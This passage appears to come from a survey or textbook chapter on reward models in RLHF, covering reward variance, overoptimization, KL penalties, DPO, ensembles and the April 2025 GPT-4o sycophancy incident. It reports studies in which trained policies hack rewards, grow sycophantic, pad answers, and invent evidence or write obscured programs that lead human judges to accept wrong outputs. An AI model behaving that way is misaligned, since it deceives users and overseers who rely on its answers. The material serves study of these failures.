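The overall size of the differences doesn't explain everything either. In a version with the smaller Pythia-1B, the researchers rescaled the reward models to have the same average variance within prompts. The variance measured in the original way still predicted how fast training progressed.

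The table also shows why off-policy accuracy can mislead. On a benchmark made from UltraFeedback answers, the model with no on-policy pairs would score higher (76.2%) than the one with only on-policy pairs (63.0%), but it scores lower on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, which is one reason to collect new labels on the policy's own answers.

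### High variance with poor accuracy

A reward model that gave 1 to Sydney and 0 to Canberra as the capital of Australia would have high reward variance and would quickly train the policy toward the wrong answer. Razin and colleagues found a milder case when they trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four and the highest reward variance with every policy. As the theory would suggest, it produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not the best true reward.

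The most accurate reward model was not always the best, and the best one depended on the policy. But in the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward while moving less far from the starting policy.

### Errors that harm, and errors that help

Ranking accuracy treats every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, published in April, sort errors by their effect on training instead:

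| Error in the score | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it |
| The wrong score is below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless the answer is the best one |
| A very rare answer gets a wrong score | Harmless at first |
| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can be helpful |

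The last row seems odd, since a mediocre answer is better than a bad one. The explanation lies in how a policy shifts probability. In the simplest version of the theory, each answer has a number, its logit, that determines its probability. During training, the logit changes at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has 93%, and a bad answer scores −1 and has 6%. The average score is 0.694. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.306, or 0.003, and the mediocre answer's at 0.93 × 0.106, or 0.099. The mediocre answer's logit rises 32 times as fast because the policy samples that answer much more often. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely, even though it has the highest score.

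Once the policy writes the mediocre answer almost every time, nearly all its answers have the same score, so the reward variance is close to zero and training stalls. If the reward model had wrongly given the mediocre answer a score of −1, only the best answer would have scored above the average, and the policy would have moved straight towards it.

Training is slower with the correct scores than with the mistaken ones, although the reward variance at the start (0.18 with the correct scores and 0.04 with the mistaken ones) would have predicted the opposite. The correct scores are slower because the variance collapses later, so measuring it only once before training can miss the problem.

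Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is p, training takes time of at least the order of p^(−14/13) with correct scores and at most the order of 1/p with the mistaken ones. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 2.9 when p is one in a million, although the true ratio of training times could be larger.

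The theory covers a much simpler setting than a real language model, with one prompt, a fixed list of answers, exact gradients and a policy far simpler than a neural network. The main theorem also assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the logits of the others. In practice, a policy that learns to answer "Canberra" probably also becomes more likely to answer "Canberra" and explain why. Shang and colleagues show that when the mediocre and best answers are similar enough that learning one makes the other more likely, the mediocre one need not be a trap, and rewarding it may even be necessary. When learning one makes the other less likely, the trap becomes worse.

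Assuming exact gradients also means that the best answer has some influence on training from the start, however rare it is. In real training, a low score for the mediocre answer helps only if the policy sometimes samples something better.

The theory also predicts that if a reward model is wrong only about sufficiently rare answers, training leads to nearly the same policy as correct scores would, but only for a limited time. For the policies to stay close, the initial probability of those answers must fall exponentially with the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short run could therefore matter in a long one.

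### When partial credit slows learning

The trap of mediocre answers can also arise in practice when a task has several requirements. Shang and colleagues added two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the answer with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the policy already met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. The mediocre answer in this case was one that met only the easier requirement. When the policy met the two requirements about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work well. The same pattern appeared with a Llama model and an OLMo model.

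The all-or-nothing reward was less reliable than this comparison suggests. With unequal requirements, it worked in only about half of the runs, and in the others the policy learned neither requirement. If a policy meets the easy requirement 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently, only 1.2% of its answers meet both. A group of eight answers then has about a 9% chance of including at least one that meets both, and a group of 96, the size used for Qwen, has about a 69% chance. With smaller groups, the policy would more often have had no successful answer to learn from.

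Partial credit can still work when requirements have different starting rates. With some other pairs of unequal requirements, the policy learned both at a similar speed under partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed. Partial credit also helped greatly in the earlier experiment on generating code that met a list of formal conditions. It is most useful when complete successes are almost absent, and most likely to hinder the policy when they are rare but frequent enough to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

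### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, math and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One area uses questions with many correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

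The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

The results with PPO were different. The researchers trained the same language model with 17 reward models, six of which are in the table. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. The best-of-16 column covers different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

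| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, deliberately corrupted | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

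A very low benchmark score reliably predicted poor results from PPO. Above about 50, however, a higher score did not improve the results further, as long as the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. The nine such reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, and their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 after PPO.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy. It was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a pretrained model with Tulu but was post-trained differently. All three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did well in best-of-16 but poorly in PPO, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished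 reward model. They do not establish why a mismatch between the reward model and the policy hurts PPO so much. Part of the reason may be that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were trained from.

A shared origin does not seem to be necessary in every case. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 public reward models, and a reward model based on Llama was the best teacher for a Qwen policy. They measured success by ArmoRM's score, while Malik and colleagues used tests of knowledge and skill, so the two results may not conflict. The table shows how much four of the 13 reward models raised ArmoRM's score, along with their accuracy on pairs from the training prompts:

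| Reward model | Accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | 0.278 | 0.376 | 0.236 | 2.187 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.218 | 2.257 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 82.8% | 0.220 | −1.945 | 0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 0.329 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 2.011 |

OffsetBias was the most accurate of the 13 reward models but did not give the best results for any policy. The InternLM reward model gave the best results for OLMo but made two other policies much worse than they were before training. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate, yet it gave the second-best results for two policies. The ranking of the reward models therefore changes with the policy.

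Shang and colleagues tried to improve ranking accuracy as a metric by ignoring errors that are harmless under their theory. Their harm-aware version doesn't count a misordered pair as a mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It also would not have revealed the worst failure, because the InternLM reward model that caused it for Llama-3.2-1B scored 85.0%, above four of the other twelve reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts predicted the gains even less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

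### Checking a judge's reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers, so we can check whether a correct choice had a good basis. For example, if a user says that a presentation went terribly, one answer might be sympathetic and use bullet points, while the other is cold. A reward model that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points chooses correctly for a bad reason. In training, it could teach the policy to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

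In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written explanations, the judges chose the answer people preferred in 74.7% and 74.1% of pairs, respectively. The researchers then used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. A policy's answer earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily with both judges, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

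The judges' reasons differed much more than their verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro compared each explanation with a reference explanation and found that 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had the wrong reasons, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When only correct verdicts with matching reasons were counted, RRM-32B scored 30.6% and Qwen3-14B 44.5%.

Across the judges in the study, this stricter score correlated at 0.947 with the trained policy's average test result, compared with 0.366 for verdicts alone. The pattern was similar on two other preference sets, including RewardBench 2.

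The gap between those correlations depends heavily on one judge. Without RRM-32B, the published figures for the other six judges give a correlation of 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for verdicts. Checking reasons therefore helped mainly by identifying the judge that later failed, and one failure is not enough to show how reliably the method would identify others. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. Its grades agreed well with people's, but that check covered only 53 examples.

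Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give correct verdicts for matching reasons. The policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter version averaged 61.7 on the tests, compared with 59.4 when the judge was trained on verdicts alone and 59.1 when it had no extra training. Training on verdicts alone raised the judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. The judge's stricter score therefore fell, yet the policy did slightly better than with the judge that had no extra training, so even the stricter score did not rank every pair of judges correctly.

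## What happens when a policy is trained against a weak reward model

A reward model that gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores mainly slows training. Wrong scores can do more damage, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. The true reward typically rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call training past the peak overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

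### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern at OpenAI in the same setting as InstructGPT. They replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with preferences, and the researchers kept a tenth of these for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout.

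To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, n alone determines the KL divergence, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. With PPO and no KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Two formulas fitted the true reward:

- best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The starting policy has a reward of 0. The constant a describes the initial gain, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

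Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so

d = a / (2b) and R = a² / (4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so

d = e^(a/b − 1) and R = b × e^(a/b − 1)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 in best-of-n sampling. The true reward peaks at 1.25, when d is 2.5. The KL divergence there is 2.5², or 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. A better proxy that lowers b to 0.15 raises the peak to 1.67, and reaching it takes about 180,000 answers. With b at 0.2, the true reward would return to 0 only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n therefore rarely goes far past its peak in practice. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

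Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The averages follow a smooth curve, but single questions do not. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows which answer a proxy with 12 million parameters chose as the number of candidates grew:

| Candidates | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
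|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 candidates, the proxy gave its highest score to the riddle's traditional answer, a sponge. With 100, it gave its highest score to a tornado. The gold model correctly scored the tornado low, but it scored a pothole above the sponge, so it is also an imperfect substitute for people. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

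### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models allowed a higher true reward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient a for every proxy size, while the coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. On this measure, a larger reward model helps mainly by making the decline in true reward later and less severe.

More preference data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Reusing the same data did not help. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and training on them four times gave 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

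A policy with 6 billion parameters did not find the proxy's errors sooner than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies. They warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow the formulas.

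Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given reward. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

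They derive the rule from a simplified model. The true rewards of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is then at most

σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The half with K limits how much a policy can gain by moving away from its starting point. Moving a normal distribution up by Δ without changing its shape produces a KL divergence of Δ² / (2σ²). If the KL divergence can be at most K, the largest such shift is σ√(2K), and Aouad and colleagues prove that no other change within that limit gains more. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the maximum gain grows linearly with d, much like the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

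The half with M comes from the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rewards of other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Setting N = 2pM gives this half, apart from a small correction. The limit applies to any use of the data, with or without a reward model.

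Suppose p is 0.001 and K is large enough not to affect the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is √(2 log 601), or 3.58 standard deviations. Doubling the data to 600,000 comparisons raises it to only 3.77. Developers would need about 65 trillion comparisons to double the original limit.

The formula also suggests when to stop optimizing. At 300,000 comparisons, its two halves are equal when K is 6.4, which corresponds to best-of-n with about 1,600 answers. Optimizing past that point cannot raise the limit and increases the harm the proxy's errors can do.

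These figures are upper limits, and a real policy may gain much less. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels. But the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons when p is 0.001.

In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were the proxies. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward it reached.

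For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, but √(log M) fitted significantly better with the two larger proxies and exact labels. These two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over the range tested. Under either curve, each doubling of the data brings only a small gain.

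The researchers also tested reweighting, which gives more weight to higher-scoring answers in the same sample, as the exact solution to the RLHF objective would. The results were similar. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning or collect human preferences, so the rule remains untested in ordinary RLHF.

### Why the true reward falls

Limited data alone would make the true reward level off. In the simplified model, the ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Some scores are too high and others too low, but they are right on average for any policy, so further optimization against this proxy never lowers the expected true reward. The expected true reward can fall only if the proxy overrates certain answers and the policy moves towards them.

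Random noise cannot explain the fall if it is the same for every answer. Suppose the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average true reward is then

proxy score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, answers that score 4 have an average true reward of 2, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore think that this kind of noise explains why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy at first, and that something else causes the later decline.

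They mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always have been better in that data, up to 300 words. A reward model that learned to favour length would rank those answers correctly, but it might also prefer 1,000 words to 300, even though the extra words had long stopped helping. Best-of-n finds such an answer only if the starting policy writes one, whereas reinforcement learning can make such answers common. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the same general explanation, that strong optimization moves the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

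The true reward can also fall when the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, even if they average zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a simple example in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers exactly.

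Although the proxy is unbiased, raising the score threshold first increases the average true reward of the selected answers and then decreases it. The average is 0 for all answers, 0.74 for those with a proxy score of at least 1, and only 0.34 for those with a score of at least 3. Excellent answers, with a true reward of 3 or more, do get high scores, but ordinary answers that the proxy overrates by chance outnumber them by 37 to 1.

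### What the KL penalty can prevent

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted only as a form of early stopping. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the true reward unchanged.

Stopping early can still be useful, but developers need some measure of the true reward to stop at the peak. The policy goes past the peak if the penalty is too weak and never reaches it if the penalty is too strong. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

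In theory, a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, an error twice as large might be only eight times as rare. Suppose one answer in a billion scores at least 1,000 points too high. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points or more. The KL divergence is only about

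0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = 0.15

With the same kind of tail, one answer in 10¹⁵ would score at least 100,000 points too high. A policy that writes such answers 0.01% of the time gains the same 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.0024. The KL penalty can therefore shrink towards zero while the gain in proxy reward remains, and almost all the policy's answers are no better than before.

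If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this strategy would require far too large a KL divergence. An error of 1,000 points would be so rare that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward as high as desired. For heavy-tailed errors, they prove that some policies have a high proxy reward and no real improvement, but they don't prove that training will find these policies.

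The tested reward models appeared to be light-tailed. On 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, the scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's answers. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.

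Kwa and colleagues conclude that heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, and that a link between error and quality is a more likely explanation. But they did not search all possible text, and other reward models may behave differently. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model scored random gibberish far below GPT-5's answers but scored optimized gibberish above them.

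### The same curve in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results can rise and fall in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with other functions of the same log-ratios. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

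For all three methods, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. With a weak KL constraint, most of the largest models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Overoptimization was worst in the smallest model, and the largest model trained with IPO showed almost none.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support the general rise and fall more strongly than they support either formula.

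The policy doesn't sample answers during DPO, so it cannot search for answers with a high score, but the training loss leaves the probabilities of most answers undetermined. Suppose the data for a prompt contain only two answers, and one person prefers the first while another prefers the second. If the two are equally likely under the reference policy, the loss is lowest when they are also equally likely under the trained policy. The loss is the same whether each has a probability of 50% or 0.1%. In the second case, the remaining 99.8% could go to an answer that nobody has judged.

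This happened in a small artificial problem with a single preference pair. All three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data and made both sequences in the pair less likely. In the summarization models, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers had little or no relation to summary quality, so developers would not have detected the decline by tracking that accuracy.

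### Longer and more flattering answers

An overoptimized policy usually produces more of some feature that the reward model overrates, and length is the simplest example. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result by Singhal and colleagues, whose reward model had learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The policy trained against it wrote longer answers of lower quality.

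Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models that had moved less from the reference. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies on simple features first. Correcting for length changed the timing of overoptimization but did not eliminate it, so length was not the only feature involved. Similarly, policies trained against process reward models add or merge steps to raise their score.

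Sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or pleasing them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment, can grow in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization increases it. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which weights each answer by exp(r / β). Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if the average of exp(r / β) is higher among answers that agree with the belief than among those that correct it.

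Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the policy agrees 40% of the time before training. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 1.0 and every correction 0.8. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the policy now agrees 83% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would now agree 7% of the time. A modest bias in the reward model therefore does the most harm where the policy is already unsure whether to agree.

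A few high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 1, while every correction scores 0.2:

| β | Average of exp(r / β), agreeing | Average of exp(r / β), correcting | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.22 | Falls |
| 0.1 | 221 | 7.4 | Rises |

The same reward model makes the policy less sycophantic under a strong KL penalty and more sycophantic under a weak one. A short or cautious training run could therefore look safe even if a longer one would be unsafe. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n has the same weakness, because a larger n gives more weight to the highest scores.

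They trace the bias to the preference data. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will learn to favour agreement. In the experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

Gao and colleagues assumed that the gold model was right, so they could not detect a policy that had learned to fool the people whose judgments define the reward. Wen and colleagues tested for this directly. One 7-billion-parameter language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

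For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. The policy earned its reward if a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks that people had made in a pilot study. The table shows the changes after PPO, in percentage points where marked:

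| Task and reward | People's approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | +18.3 points |

Training hardly improved the outputs' accuracy. The last column includes only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier problems cannot explain the increase. When answering questions, the trained policies supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtle logical errors. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, so some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

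People with more time might have caught more of these errors, but many real preference labels also come from people in a hurry. Human approval in this experiment improved along with the proxy reward, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that training had worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which by its count 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

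By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's later account says that the company combines several reward signals in training, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' ratings can favour agreement, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

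Changing only the weights on the reward signals can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores −0.5 on the main signal and +0.4 on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.32, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the total is +0.04, so training encourages it.

OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was not an independent check on the new reward signal, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

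The account does not establish how much the new signal contributed, because the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

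## Ways to depend less on one reward model

OpenAI trained the April 2025 version of GPT-4o on several reward signals, and the model still became sycophantic. Adding signals helps only if they correct one another's mistakes. The main remedies address different weaknesses, and each still relies on something that can fail:

| Weakness | Remedy | What the remedy still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes peculiar to one reward model | Combine several reward models | Members that make different mistakes |
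| Too little data on the trained policy's answers | Collect new labels as the policy changes | People who judge the new answers well |
| High scores for length, flattery or other exploits | Train a model to ignore or detect them | Preference data or examples that reveal the exploit |
| One number with no stated basis | Use written reasons, rubrics or automatic checks | A sound judge, rubric or set of tests |

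Early stopping and the KL penalty only limit how far a policy follows a faulty reward. These remedies try to improve the reward itself.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. A more cautious rule takes the lowest score, so an answer does well only if every member rates it highly. Another rule penalizes disagreement:

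reward = average score − c × variance of the scores

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. With c at 0.5 and invented scores, the rules work as follows:

| Answer about Australia's capital | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, with a short explanation | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Sydney, stated confidently | 3.0, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
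| Canberra, with a page of padding | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

One reward model scores the Sydney answer far too high. Averaging the scores still ranks that answer above the short Canberra answer, while the two cautious rules rank it below. No rule helps with the padded answer, because all three reward models score it too high.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningful only if its reward models share a zero point, which ordinary preference training does not provide. If one model scored every answer 10 points higher, the lowest score would almost always come from the others. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided this by also training each model to keep the sum of its scores for the two answers in a preference pair close to 0.

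*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of ensembles in a setting much like Gao and colleagues'. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels in place of people. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of these labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in their random seeds.

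In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

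Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They suspected that ensemble members built on the same pretrained model would be too alike, so they pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch. They used best-of-n to choose Reddit summaries, and a larger reward model to compare these with the supervised policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 90.0% of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3% with members that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

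Even the separately pretrained ensembles did not stop five exploits:

- Chat answers in list format rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter instead.
- Those summaries also left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

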